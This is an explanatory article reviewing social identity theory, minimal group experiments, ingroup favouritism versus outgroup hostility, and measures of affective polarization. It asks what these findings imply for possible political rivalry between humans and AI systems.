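# Social identity, intergroup bias and affective polarization between humans and AI systems

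## What do social identity, intergroup bias and affective polarization mean?

Social identity is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to a group, such as a nation, a religion or a profession. Psychologists use the idea to explain intergroup bias, which is any systematic difference in how people judge or treat members of their own group (the ingroup) and members of a group they see as other (the outgroup). Political scientists also use it to explain affective polarization, the dislike and distrust between political camps, as distinct from their disagreement over policy. All three ideas come from the study of humans, but they also bear on the newer question of whether "human" and "AI" would become rival identities if AI systems held political standing. Political standing here means a vote, legal rights of their own or some other recognized share in public decisions.

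No society has given AI systems that standing, so nobody has been able to observe what happens. The case therefore rests on inference, partly from decades of research on human groups and partly from experiments with today's AI systems. AI systems here include any artificial agent, from a scripted bot or a robot to a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce language). The machines in these experiments have nothing to win or lose politically, and it is hard to say which way this skews the inference. People who think of a chatbot as a tool may feel none of the rivalry they would feel towards a voting bloc. But they may also treat a machine without rights more carelessly than one whose interests the law recognized.

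### Social identity theory

In the 1970s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who had studied boys at holiday camps, offered a leading account of conflict between groups. He attributed hostility to real conflicts of interest, in which two groups want the same scarce thing and only one can have it. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, accepted that such conflicts matter but thought they were not always necessary or sufficient for hostility. Minimal group experiments, which sort strangers into groups on a trivial or random basis, had produced discrimination with no interests at stake, which suggested that group membership itself played a part.

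Their explanation assumes that people want to think well of themselves. People's self-image depends partly on the groups they belong to, and they judge a group's worth by comparing it with others. So they look for comparisons that favour their own group, and may create them, for instance by giving the other group less. There is less evidence for this motive than for the behaviour it was meant to explain. Researchers first expected that a favourable comparison would raise the individual's self-esteem, but Jetten (2025) reports in the encyclopedia entry *Social Identity* that they have largely abandoned that hypothesis for lack of evidence.

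Tajfel and Turner's theory predicts that groups will compete only under three conditions. Members must have made the group part of their self-concept, and being labelled by outsiders is not enough. The situation must allow a comparison on something people value. The other group must also seem relevant for comparison, which depends on factors such as similarity, proximity and how prominent it is at the time. People are more likely to see a rival in a system that writes, argues and does paid work than in a spreadsheet, and a system that voted would be a likelier rival still. It is much less clear whether many people value being human as a group membership, in the way they value a nationality or a faith.

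Tajfel and Turner also thought it mattered whether people believe they can leave their group. People who expect talent, work or luck to move them into a higher group tend to deal with others as individuals. Where people think they can't leave, as in a caste system, they act more as group members, behave more uniformly towards the outgroup and treat its members as interchangeable. No human can become an AI system, so the boundary between the two is about as closed as possible. But a closed boundary does not guarantee conflict. Tajfel and Turner pointed to stratified societies where antagonism was lower because both the higher and the lower group accepted the ranking, though the lower group's self-esteem suffered. Open conflict tended to return when the lower group stopped accepting its place.

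### Self-categorization theory

Identity salience is how much a group membership is on a person's mind and shapes their judgement in a given situation. It can change while the person's memberships stay the same. A nurse from Lyon thinks of herself as a nurse during her shift, because the people around her are doctors, porters and patients. When she hears French at the next table on holiday in Osaka, she thinks of herself as French and starts talking to a compatriot she would have walked past at home.

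Turner and colleagues developed self-categorization theory in the 1980s to explain shifts of this kind. Hornsey (2008), in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory*, traces how it grew out of social identity theory. In self-categorization theory, people can think of themselves as individuals, as members of a group of humans in contrast to other groups, or as human beings. As one of these levels becomes more prominent, the others become less so. When a group identity is prominent, people see themselves and their fellow members less as individuals and more as examples of a typical member, and they use their idea of that typical member to guide how they think and behave.

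Which identity becomes active depends on accessibility and fit. Accessibility is how readily the category comes to mind, whether from habit or because something has just prompted it. Fit is how well the category seems to match real differences. Turner's group expressed part of fit as the meta-contrast ratio, which compares the differences a person perceives between categories with those they perceive within them. In the Osaka restaurant, the two French speakers seem far more like each other than like the rest of the room, so the ratio is high. In Lyon, nearly everyone in the room is French, so nationality separates almost nobody. Fit also rises when members behave in line with an observer's stereotype of their group.

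By this reasoning, "human" becomes useful for telling the parties apart only when some of them are AI systems. "Human being" is at the top of Turner's scheme because it includes everyone who might otherwise belong to rival groups. Psychologists call this a superordinate identity. An AI system with political standing would be outside it, so the widest identity people have could begin to work like an ordinary ingroup. This is an extrapolation, since Turner's groups were groups of humans.

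People interacting with a machine may apply social categories other than "human" and "machine". Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment in which teams worked under managers presented as human or AI, and as male, female or of no stated gender. Participants who missed out on an award judged female AI managers especially harshly. They seem to have applied gender categories to AI managers. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), an experiment on race and gender cues in a simulated AI job interview, concludes more generally in its literature review that social identity effects with AI systems vary with how salient the identity is and how much is at stake.

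### Favouritism, hostility and polarization

Suppose a river divides a town. Shopkeepers on the east bank hire their neighbours' children and donate to the east-bank school, but they bear the west bank no ill will. This is ingroup favouritism, which means giving more to one's own group without necessarily wishing the other group harm. Then, after a series of bad-tempered football matches, people on the east bank would happily pay to see the west bank's club go bankrupt. This is outgroup hostility, which means wanting the other group to lose, even if oneself or one's own group loses something too. It is not yet affective polarization, because both banks vote for the same mix of parties and the quarrel isn't political. Affective polarization would arise if each bank acquired its own party and each party's supporters came to dislike and distrust the other's, even if the two parties proposed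 identical budgets.

Everyday talk about "tribalism" often overlooks the difference between favouring one's own group and being hostile to others. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that psychologists had overlooked it too, by assuming that love of one's own group goes with hatred of others. With Donald Campbell, Brewer had studied 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost all of them rated themselves above every other group on traits such as honesty and trustworthiness. Yet the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much social distance it kept from outsiders was essentially zero. A sample of 30 groups is small enough to miss a modest correlation, but Brewer found the same independence in laboratory work and in research on patriotism.

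Favouritism can do a lot of damage without hostility. Brewer's examples include outsiders getting less help in ambiguous situations and less benefit of the doubt when they behave badly. The central thesis of *With malice toward none* (2014) is that ingroup favouritism is a prime cause of discrimination, and that helping the advantaged produces unequal treatment at least as readily as harming the disadvantaged does. A society could therefore treat humans and AI systems very unequally even if nobody hated AI systems.

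Hostility can also exist without an ingroup. Brewer thought that a person who loathes some group, but feels no attachment to a group of their own and gains nothing for one, is not showing intergroup behaviour. The attitude is closer to a phobia. Someone who detests chatbots but has no particular feeling for humanity would fit this description, and social identity theory would explain little of their hostility.

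The standard account of affective polarization is Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues' *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (2019). They treat party allegiance as a social identity that naturally leads to partisan dislike, even without extreme opinions. They note that in some settings, dislike between the parties has grown while their supporters' policy views have moved closer together. Their account differs from Brewer's on a point that matters a good deal for AI systems. Iyengar and colleagues write that any division into ingroup and outgroup, however trivial, triggers negative evaluations of the outgroup as well as warmth towards the ingroup. Brewer's evidence suggests that warmth towards the ingroup arises easily, but hostility towards the outgroup needs something more.

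### From a category to a hostile bloc

A hostile bloc is a constituency that acts together politically and will give up gains of its own to make the other side lose. Getting there from a mere category takes four steps:

1. People notice the category and sort one another by it.
2. They favour their own side.
3. They come to dislike the other side.
4. They act on that dislike politically.

Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. There are known cases of people stopping at each point along the way.

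People can be keenly aware of a group division without favouring their own side. Tajfel and Turner cite older research in which members of subordinate groups, including Black Americans, Māori and French Canadians, often rated their own group below the dominant one, though this was changing fast by the 1970s. Jetten reports that strong identification with a group does not lead straightforwardly to favouritism, which increases in competitive settings and decreases in cooperative ones. Yasseri and colleagues review studies in which people even preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, particularly on analytical and predictive tasks.

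Brewer described several conditions that can link favouring one's own group to disliking other groups, including a conviction of moral superiority and a sense of threat. A study of Black South Africans by John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing illustrates the role of threat. Those who identified more strongly with their own group thought worse of Afrikaners, the dominant group with whom they perceived a conflict, but not of English-speaking whites or of whites in general.

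Dislike does not necessarily lead to political action. Contempt often makes people avoid one another, and Brewer observed that groups have lived in mutual contempt for long periods without fighting. Political scientists openly dispute the link. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes a 2026 survey experiment in nine democracies, in which researchers told some participants that people across political divides have a lot in common and asked them to name three similarities. The exercise reduced dislike by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. It also made participants less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles and compromise. In the United States it had none of these effects. According to *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, some American scholars foresee dire consequences,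 while others doubt that hostility to the other party weakens support for democratic norms at all. Even the experiment's positive results concern attitudes reported in a survey, in which participants did not have to give up anything to make an opponent lose.

The steps can also feed back on one another. Brewer stressed that political leaders use existing group differences to mobilize followers, and that a common outside threat makes a group more cohesive. In that case political action comes early and produces the dislike. Social identity theory gives limited guidance here because it is a theory of intergroup behaviour in general. *From social to political identity*, a critical examination of the theory, notes that work on identity has influenced quantitative research into political behaviour less than one might expect.

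In experiments with AI systems, researchers often find a machine penalty, meaning that people are less generous or cooperative when they believe their partner is a machine. At most, this is evidence that people favour other humans. Sharing less money with a bot doesn't show that a person wants it harmed, let alone that they would vote against its interests.

### Two possible divisions

A political split over AI can mean that humans oppose AI systems, or that humans oppose each other on questions about AI, such as whether AI systems should have rights or who should profit from their work.

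A split between humans and AI systems would require AI systems that count as participants in politics, and so far there are none. Researchers would also have two sides to study, because AI systems might be biased against humans. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tested whether agents running on language models show intergroup bias, and whether that bias changes when the other side appears to be human. The four steps apply less neatly to AI systems than to people. A researcher can measure whether an AI system gives more to other AI systems, but that doesn't establish whether it dislikes anyone. Yasseri and colleagues warn against reading intentions or moral commitments into machine behaviour just because it resembles a human pattern.

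A split among humans over AI does not require any of this. It could form while AI systems remain property, and research on parties and partisans applies to it directly, since everyone involved is a person. People could also switch sides quickly by changing their minds about AI regulation. On Brewer's account, the level of hostility would depend largely on whether the split followed existing divisions. A society is most prone to hostility when it divides in two along a single line, and less so when its divisions cut across each other. If opinions on AI divided every party, church and region evenly, most people would have allies from those groups on the other side of the AI question.

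The two splits could also merge. Tajfel and Turner observed that the more intense a conflict between groups, the more disgrace attaches to the "renegade" or "traitor" who sides with the enemy. If people came to see "human" as one side in a conflict with AI systems, the humans who spoke up for those systems might be the most exposed to that disgrace.

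## Is sorting people into groups enough to make them discriminate?

Dividing people into groups on a trivial basis is usually enough to make them give more to their own group, but it much less often makes them harm the other group. Psychologists have found this in more than fifty years of minimal group experiments.

### Tajfel's experiments

Henri Tajfel's team wanted to know how little it takes to make people discriminate. Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, recounts that the team planned to start with groups that had almost no features and add features one at a time until discrimination appeared, but it appeared at the first stage, before the team had added any.

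Tajfel and colleagues published the experiments in 1971 as *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour*. Their participants were boys of 14 and 15. Some guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, and others chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy in private which group his answers had put him in, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group. The assignment was actually random, according to *Minimal Group Effect* by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas. The boys were not strangers, since 64 of them came from the same year group at one Bristol school, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. But no boy knew which of his schoolmates were in his group, so he couldn't use the task to reward his friends.

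Each boy then divided money between two other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never give money to himself, and at the end he would collect whatever the others had given him. The groups had no history, never met as groups and had nothing to compete for, so he had no obvious selfish reason to favor either one.

### How the matrices work

The boys made their choices on matrices. A matrix has two rows of numbers, one for each recipient, and the participant picks a single column. Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, gives a well-known example with thirteen columns. The top row rises from 7 to 19 in steps of one, and the bottom row from 1 to 25 in steps of two. Suppose the top row belongs to a member of the participant's own group. With the columns numbered from 0 to 12, five of them look like this:

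| | Column 0 | Column 3 | Column 6 | Column 9 | Column 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingroup member gets | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Outgroup member gets | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Joint total | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| Ingroup member's lead | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

Column 12 gives the highest joint total and the most to the ingroup member, who gets 19. Column 0 gives the ingroup member the biggest lead over the outgroup member, but he gets only 7. Column 6 is an equal split.

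Experimenters also present the matrix with the recipients swapped, so that the ingroup member has the row from 1 to 25. Column 12 then gives 25 to the ingroup and 19 to the outgroup, which maximizes the joint total, the ingroup's gain and the ingroup's lead. Someone who cares only about the ingroup's gain will choose column 12 in both versions, while someone who cares only about its lead will choose column 12 in the swapped version and column 0 in the original.

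Pull scores measure this. Blank imagines a person who picks column 10 when all the aims agree and column 3 when they conflict. The conflict moved the person's choice seven columns away from the best total, so the pull of the difference between groups is 10 − 3 = 7. The pull of gain is based on steps towards the biggest lead. The person took 10 steps when the aims agreed and 9 when they conflicted, because column 3 is nine steps from the right-hand end, so this pull is 10 − 9 = 1. Each score can range from −12 to 12, but their absolute values can't add up to more than 12. Blank treats the remainder, here 4, as the pull of fairness. A person who always picks the middle column scores zero on both pulls and 12 on fairness.

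Fairness was a strong influence from the start, and Blank notes that the equal split is often the most common choice. The boys still gave more to their own group on average, and in some cases they gave up points for the ingroup to secure a bigger lead. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* (Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues, 2016) says this sacrifice interested Tajfel most because economic self-interest could not easily explain it. But the boy making the choice lost nothing himself. When he chose 7 and 1 over 19 and 25, an anonymous member of his group got 12 fewer points.

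Average pull scores can also hide a minority who discriminate a lot among a larger number who hardly do so at all. In an experiment by Blank with 32 participants, the average pull of the difference between groups was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet it was the dominant aim for about seven people, while fairness was dominant for about fifteen. Some of the apparent fairness may be noise, because people who choose columns at random also look fair by this method.

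Later researchers have reproduced this favouritism many times. Otten describes a comparison by Pinter and Greenwald in which openly random assignment, or merely asking people to imagine belonging to a group, produced about as much favouritism as the painting pretext. So people don't need to believe that their group shares their taste in art to favour it. Most of the samples have been students in rich Western countries, but Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found favouritism in every country they studied, though its size varied a good deal. Overall, having an ingroup partner multiplied the odds of a generous decision by 4.57. At that ratio, someone who would be generous to an outgroup member half the time would be generous to an ingroup member about 82% of the time.

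### Positive distinctiveness or expected return

Tajfel first thought that the boys were following social expectations about how to treat their own side. He and Turner later attributed the behaviour to people's wish for their group to compare favourably with others, which psychologists call positive distinctiveness. In a minimal group experiment, the groups can differ only in points, so people use points to create a favourable difference.

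Rabbie, Schot and Visser suspected that the boys favoured their own group out of self-interest. No boy could pay himself, so each depended on the others for his pay. If the overestimators all favour overestimators, each of them earns more, and a boy who expects his group to behave this way may feel he should do the same. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues developed the idea into a theory called bounded generalized reciprocity. According to the summary in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015), people trust members of their own group to cooperate and want a reputation within the group for cooperating. They expect someone in the group to return their favours, though not necessarily the person they helped.

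If people favour their own group because they expect favours in return, as Yamagishi argues, favouritism should disappear when nobody can return the favour. Karp, Jin, Yamagishi and Shinotsuka tested this by paying some participants a fixed sum that didn't depend on anyone's allocations. Those participants didn't favour their group. Rabbie's team told some participants that only the outgroup's allocations would determine their pay, and those participants gave more to the outgroup. Both results are hard to explain if people simply want their group to win.

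Simpson found evidence that seemed to favour social identity theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better still by exploiting a partner who cooperates. When the players move in turn, the second player already knows what the first has done, so they don't have to worry about being exploited. The game ends after the second player's move, so they can't expect a reward for cooperating either. Simpson's second players still treated members of their own group better.

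Yamagishi and Mifune replied that such players might still care about their reputation, because each knew the other's group. They tested this with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. Dictators favoured their own group when the recipient would know which group the dictator belonged to. When the recipient wouldn't know, and so couldn't expect generosity from a fellow member, the favouritism disappeared. But when Ockenfels and Werner ran a similar test with real university groups, concealing the dictator's membership weakened the favouritism but didn't eliminate it.

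The most useful summary of this dispute is *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It measured favouritism with the effect size *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. Across all the studies, *d* was 0.32, which is small to medium. If the results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about an ingroup member would be more cooperative than one about an outgroup member roughly 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

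Favouritism was stronger where players' outcomes depended on one another (*d* = 0.42) than where they did not, as in the dictator game (*d* = 0.19). It was also stronger when both players knew each other's group than when only one did, as Yamagishi would expect. Reciprocity therefore seems to account for a good part of the bias. The cause of the remaining 0.19 is less clear. It could be pride in the group or, in dictator games where the recipient knew the dictator's group, concern for reputation.

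The two explanations may not be completely separable. Durrheim and colleagues cite an experiment by Platow, Grace and Smithson in which merely categorizing people made them feel that they depended on one another. De Dreu and colleagues (2023) argue that identifying with a group is more likely a consequence of cooperating than a cause of it. In *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas*, Dorrough, Glöckner and colleagues (2015) had students play a series of games with people from their own city and university and from another. Durrheim and colleagues report that the students showed no favouritism in the first round, but that it grew as the games went on, along with the expectation that members of their own group would cooperate.

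If people favour their own group because they expect favours in return, they should favour humans over AI systems mainly where they count on only the humans to repay them. An AI system with a record of returning favours could then reduce this bias. Such a record would help less if the bias comes from pride in being human.

### Bias without groups

Some more recent experiments used no groups. Eliane Deschrijver and colleagues had participants allocate resources to one other person who had made either the same trivial choice as they had or a different one. According to *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025), people discriminated against someone who preferred a different painting or gave a different dot estimate, using the same strategies as in group experiments. They did so even when the only difference was the outcome of a coin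 toss.

Zhuang and colleagues repeated the dot version with 500 people in the United States. Half believed the other party was human, and the other half allocated money to an AI agent. In the human condition, all three average pull scores were above zero, so participants gave more to a person whose guess matched their own. The pull towards the largest possible difference at the expense of the total was the weakest.

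Neither explanation easily accounts for this "sheer difference" result. Nobody had told the participants that they belonged to a group whose standing they could raise, and they could expect no favour in return because the other person allocated nothing to them. A supporter of self-categorization theory could reply that "people who guessed the same as me" is already a category, and that participants may have sorted themselves without prompting, which the design can't rule out.

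Otten reviews another possibility, that people who think well of themselves extend that good opinion to a new ingroup without needing to compare it with an outgroup. Everett and colleagues report an experiment that fits this view, in which Gaertner and colleagues found ingroup favouritism with no outgroup present. If similarity to oneself is enough to produce favouritism, some apparent group loyalty may be a milder preference for people who resemble oneself. By the same reasoning, a person might favour an AI system that agreed with them over a human who didn't.

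### Favouring one side or harming the other

A participant who chooses 7 points for the ingroup member and 1 for the outgroup member, over 19 and 25, gives the outgroup member 24 fewer points. The matrix can't show whether that participant wanted the outgroup to suffer or only wanted the ingroup to be ahead. One way to tell is to have participants distribute unpleasant outcomes instead of money or points, as Amélie Mummendey and colleagues did. Anyone who wanted the outgroup to end up worse off could have done so just as easily, yet Brewer reports that the bias almost disappeared.

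Psychologists call this the positive-negative asymmetry. Otten, who worked on it with Mummendey, reports that it also applies to judgements of character, with people in minimal groups claiming more good traits for their own group but not reliably assigning more bad ones to the other. But according to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, a 2017 review of four decades of research by Pechar and Kranton found that some studies confirmed the asymmetry while others did not.

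The same review found that making group identity salient increased discrimination more consistently than any other factor. Bias grew when experimenters presented group membership as chosen instead of random, or made members feel they shared a common fate. It also grew when experimenters emphasized loyalty or competition, or portrayed the outgroup as immoral. Reminding people of egalitarian values reduced bias.

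Brewer's explanation for the reluctance to harm outsiders partly resembles Yamagishi's. Humans survive by helping one another, but a person who helps everybody will sometimes get nothing back. Limiting help to a recognized group, whose members all have the same obligation, reduces that risk. This gives people a reason to help insiders first, but no reason to attack outsiders. An informant in Brewer's East African research spoke of outsiders in mild terms: "we have our ways and they have their ways".

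In *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation*, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) devised a game that offers a more direct test, because helping one's own group and harming the other are separate choices. Everett and colleagues describe a typical version with two groups of three. Each player starts with two units of money and can keep them or contribute to one of two pools. A contribution to the within-group pool gives one unit to each member of the player's group, including the player. A contribution to the between-group pool does the same, but also takes one unit from each member of the other group.

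Contributing to either pool costs the player two units and returns one, so a purely selfish player keeps the money. If all three members of a group contribute, each pays two units and receives three, for a net gain of one. But if everyone in both groups uses the between-group pool, each player pays two units, gains three from their own group's contributions and loses three from the other group's, ending up two units worse off than if nobody had contributed.

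Contributing to either pool costs the same and helps the ingroup equally. The only reason to choose the between-group pool is to leave the other group worse off, whether out of malice or to gain a lead. In the 2008 experiment, players put nearly all their contributions into the within-group pool. Halevy and colleagues later had groups play repeatedly and stirred up conflict between half of them beforehand. Everett and colleagues report that players still preferred helping their own group to hurting the other.

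An older game offered only the between-group pool, so players who contributed to it could look aggressive when they may only have wanted to help their teammates. The same confusion is possible outside the laboratory when people can support their own side only by joining a fight against the other.

However, some evidence points to hostility toward outgroups. Durrheim and colleagues describe an experiment by Cacault, Goette, Lalive and Thoenig in which groups of three could contribute to a fund that reduced the other group's earnings or, at no extra cost, to one that benefited both groups. Some chose to reduce the other group's earnings. Everett and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people can take pleasure in an outgroup's misfortunes, and that this is distinct from caring more about their own group. People may therefore feel hostility that they don't act on in a laboratory game,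 particularly one played for small sums.

People may have little reason to hate a randomly assigned group. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, therefore ran Halevy's game with football fans and supporters of political parties. They also created a version in which participants contributing to their own group could either help the other group too or withhold that help. Participants were generally reluctant to do active harm, and stronger enmity between the groups produced more hostile choices only when hostility meant withholding help.

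The exception was an outgroup defined by its moral position, which participants were more willing to harm. Political movements often define themselves in moral terms, so this may be the most worrying finding for a dispute over the standing of AI systems. With other outgroups, participants reliably favoured their own side but did little to harm the other, even in a game where harming it cost a player no more than leaving it alone.

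## What turns political disagreement into dislike of the other side?

Political disagreement can turn into dislike when people come to see a party or a cause as part of who they are. But some of the dislike that seems to come from group identity may be a reaction to policies that people object to, and political scientists disagree about how much. Most of their evidence is about Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Britain's vote on leaving the European Union is a useful second case because it produced two political identities that had barely existed before.

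### How researchers measure dislike

The most common measure of affective polarization is the feeling thermometer. Survey respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as the neutral point, and researchers subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of the respondent's own party. Someone who gives their own party 70 and the other party 30 gets a score of 40. So does someone who gives them 95 and 55, although that person rates both parties above neutral. The score shows the size of the gap but not whether hostility or favouritism produced it, so researchers need to look at the two ratings separately.

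*Affect, Not Ideology* (Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, 2012) used decades of American surveys to track how partisans felt about each party. The gap between their ratings of the two parties grew because ratings of the other party fell by about 15 points between 1988 and 2008, to just above 30, while ratings of their own party stayed at around 70. For comparison, Republicans in 2008 gave people on welfare an average of 50, and gay men and lesbians 42. The share of partisans who rated the other party below 50 rose from 40% in the 1980s to 63% in 2008.

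When respondents rate "the Republican Party", they could be thinking of the president or a neighbour. In 1980 and 1982, interviewers asked about both the parties and their supporters, and respondents were about five points warmer towards the other party's supporters than towards the party itself. *A New Measure of Affective Polarization* (Campos and Federico, 2025) cites a later experiment by Druckman and Levendusky with a similar result. Thermometer ratings may therefore measure feelings about politicians more than about fellow citizens.

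Other questions ask about ordinary supporters directly. For trait ratings, respondents say which words describe each party's supporters. In 1960, 33% of American partisans called their own party's supporters intelligent, and 27% said the same of their opponents. By 2008, the figures were 62% and 14%. Questions about social distance ask how close a relationship people would accept with a member of the other group. The standard version asks how parents would feel if a son or daughter married a supporter of the other party. Iyengar and colleagues compared the shares who said they would be displeased (in 1960) or upset (in 2008):

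| Respondent's party | 1960 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican (US) | 5% | 27% |
| Democratic (US) | 4% | 20% |
| Conservative (UK) | 12% | 10% |
| Labour (UK) | 3% | 19% |

Interviewers asked the question face to face in 1960, while respondents in 2008 answered online and chose from different options. Iyengar and colleagues accept that the real increase may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The answer options clearly matter. In 2010, when the options ran from "very happy" to "very unhappy", 49% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats chose an unhappy answer, and American parents' feelings are unlikely to have changed that much since 2008.

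Campos and Federico think that a single score also hides differences between three attitudes. Othering is the belief that the two parties' supporters are fundamentally different. Aversion is disliking and avoiding the other party's members. Moralization is the belief that one's own party identity reflects basic convictions about right and wrong. Campos and Federico wrote 45 statements about these attitudes and cut them to nine, three for each attitude, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They dropped a statement about not wanting one's child to marry someone from the other party early on, because the answers weren't closely enough related to any of the three attitudes.

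Aversion and moralization were only weakly correlated, at about 0.25. Many people who see their party as a moral cause don't especially avoid their opponents. This distinction matters because participants in Weisel and Böhm's experiments were more willing to harm an outgroup defined by its moral position. Researchers can't identify people who see politics in moral terms from a thermometer rating alone.

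### Discrimination in tests and games

People may exaggerate their dislike in a survey, where doing so has no consequences, or play it down to seem polite. In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), Iyengar and Westwood used tests in which respondents had less control over their answers or had to choose between people.

They first gave about 2,000 adults a timed sorting task that measured whether participants were quicker to pair words such as "wonderful" with symbols of one party than with symbols of the other. Democrats and Republicans differed widely (*d* = 0.95), more than Black and white participants did on a version about race (*d* = 0.61). The partisan difference was even larger on the thermometer (*d* = 1.72), which gave people time to consider their answers, so there was little sign that they were hiding their partisan feeling.

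In another experiment, about 1,000 people read the résumés of two school-leavers and chose which should win a scholarship. The researchers varied the students' grades and included one clue to a student's politics, which was being president of the Young Democrats or the Young Republicans. About 80% of partisans chose the student from their own party. Even when the Republican student had better grades, a Democrat had only a 30% chance of choosing him. In a separate version about race, white participants slightly favoured the Black student.

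Only one student could win, so a vote for one's own side was also a vote against the other. To separate favoritism toward one's own party from hostility toward the other, Iyengar and Westwood had 1,252 people divide $10 with recipients described as Democrats, Republicans, independents or people of no stated party. In the dictator game, players gave 67 cents more to a member of their own party than to someone of no stated party, and 63 cents less to an opponent. In a trust game, the researchers tripled whatever the player sent, and the recipient could return some of it. Players in this game gave members of their own party 30 cents more than someone of no stated party, and opponents 63 cents less.

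Iyengar and Westwood concluded that partisans' animosity towards opponents matters more than favouritism towards their own side. Their trust game supports this, but in the dictator game the two were about equal. Players also keep whatever they don't give away, which weakens the evidence of animosity. Giving an opponent less than a stranger doesn't show that a partisan would give up their own money to make an opponent poorer.

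Iyengar and Westwood suggest two reasons why partisan bias was stronger than racial bias. Most Americans accept that they shouldn't openly discriminate by race, but no similar norm protects political opponents. People also choose their party, so others can blame them for it. Open hostility toward AI systems could be easier for the first reason, because few people would feel ashamed to insult a machine. But an AI system didn't choose to be one, so people would have more reason to blame it for its politics than for what it is.

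### Identity or policy

Iyengar and colleagues argued in 2012 that policy disagreement explained only a small part of partisan dislike. They used surveys from 1988 and 2004 to test whether partisans with stronger policy views rated the two parties further apart. Views on cultural questions such as abortion and gay rights made no clear difference. Views on social welfare made a difference roughly as large as that between weak and strong partisans, which seems too large to dismiss. Their better argument is that the link between social welfare views and party ratings changed little among Democrats between the two surveys, although it strengthened among Republicans.

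Election campaigns may be part of the cause, because attacks on the other party remind people which side they are on. During the 2008 campaign, partisans became more polarized, and the change was about twice as large in the closely contested states where campaigning was heaviest. Both the rise and the difference between states were small. McMurtrie (2025), in *Measuring affective polarization, examining its potential as a sociopolitical stressor*, surveyed Americans over the three months before the 2024 election and found no general rise in polarization. But when individuals came to expect more prejudice from their political opponents, their own polarization tended to rise afterwards, so some of the dislike may be defensive.

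Mason (2015) put more weight on how people's identities align. Suppose a Democrat attends a church where half the congregation votes Republican. When a politician insults Republicans, the insult applies to people she knows from church. If the Republicans leave for another church, she no longer has friends on the other side, and an attack on her party starts to feel like an attack on her faith as well, even though her policy views have not changed. Mason describes the result as an electorate that "may agree on many things, but nonetheless cannot get along".

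It's hard to test whether people dislike someone for their party or their opinions, because people guess one from the other. If a Democrat dislikes Sam after hearing that Sam is a Republican, the reason could be Sam's party or the view on abortion that the Democrat assumes Sam holds. Telling the Democrat only Sam's view on abortion doesn't solve the problem, because the Democrat will guess Sam's party from it.

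Orr and Huber, in *The Policy Basis of Measured Partisan Animosity in the United States*, tried to separate the effects of party and policy by asking people to rate fictional individuals. Some descriptions gave only the person's party, some only a policy position, and some both, combined at random. Sharing a party had about 71% as much effect on the ratings as sharing a policy position when each appeared alone. When both appeared, the effect of party fell by about 52% and the effect of policy by only about 10%, so party had about 38% as much effect as policy. Participants preferred someone from the other party who agreed with them on the issue to a member of their own party who didn't.

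Orr and Huber also asked people to imagine planning the seating at a friend's wedding so that everyone would have a good time. Participants could learn three things about each guest. They most often asked how the guest knew the couple and about the guest's personality and hobbies. Only about 20% asked about political party, and considerably fewer did when they could ask about policy views instead.

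Dias and Lelkes (2021), in *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, offered a different interpretation. People who seem to be reacting to someone's policy position, such as a view on gun control, may be reacting to the party loyalty it signals. They compared "branded" positions, which people associate with one party, with equally prominent positions that people don't associate with either. Once participants knew a person's branded positions, the person's party made almost no further difference. Unbranded positions had a much smaller effect, but when the researchers randomly linked one to a party, it began to work like a branded position. Positions that showed disloyalty to the person's own party weakened the effect of party the most.

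Dias and Lelkes concluded that partisan identity is the main source of the dislike, but policy disagreement also had a substantial effect in their results. Even disagreement on issues not associated with either party reduced the effect of party on thermometer ratings by about a third, and the total effect of policy on those ratings was larger than that of party. The two effects were about equal on questions about how socially close people wanted to be to someone.

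In *Is affective polarization driven by identity, loyalty, or substance?*, Orr, Fowler and Huber (2023) found little convincing evidence that people care about party identity for its own sake. They showed how hard it is to change what participants believe about a person's party without also changing what they believe about the person's policies, and the reverse. They said that researchers would need new designs to measure the effect of party identity. When loyalty to the party conflicted with agreement on policy, partisans cared much more about agreement. Fiorina (2024), another sceptic, thought affective polarization was a plausible hypothesis that researchers had accepted too quickly.

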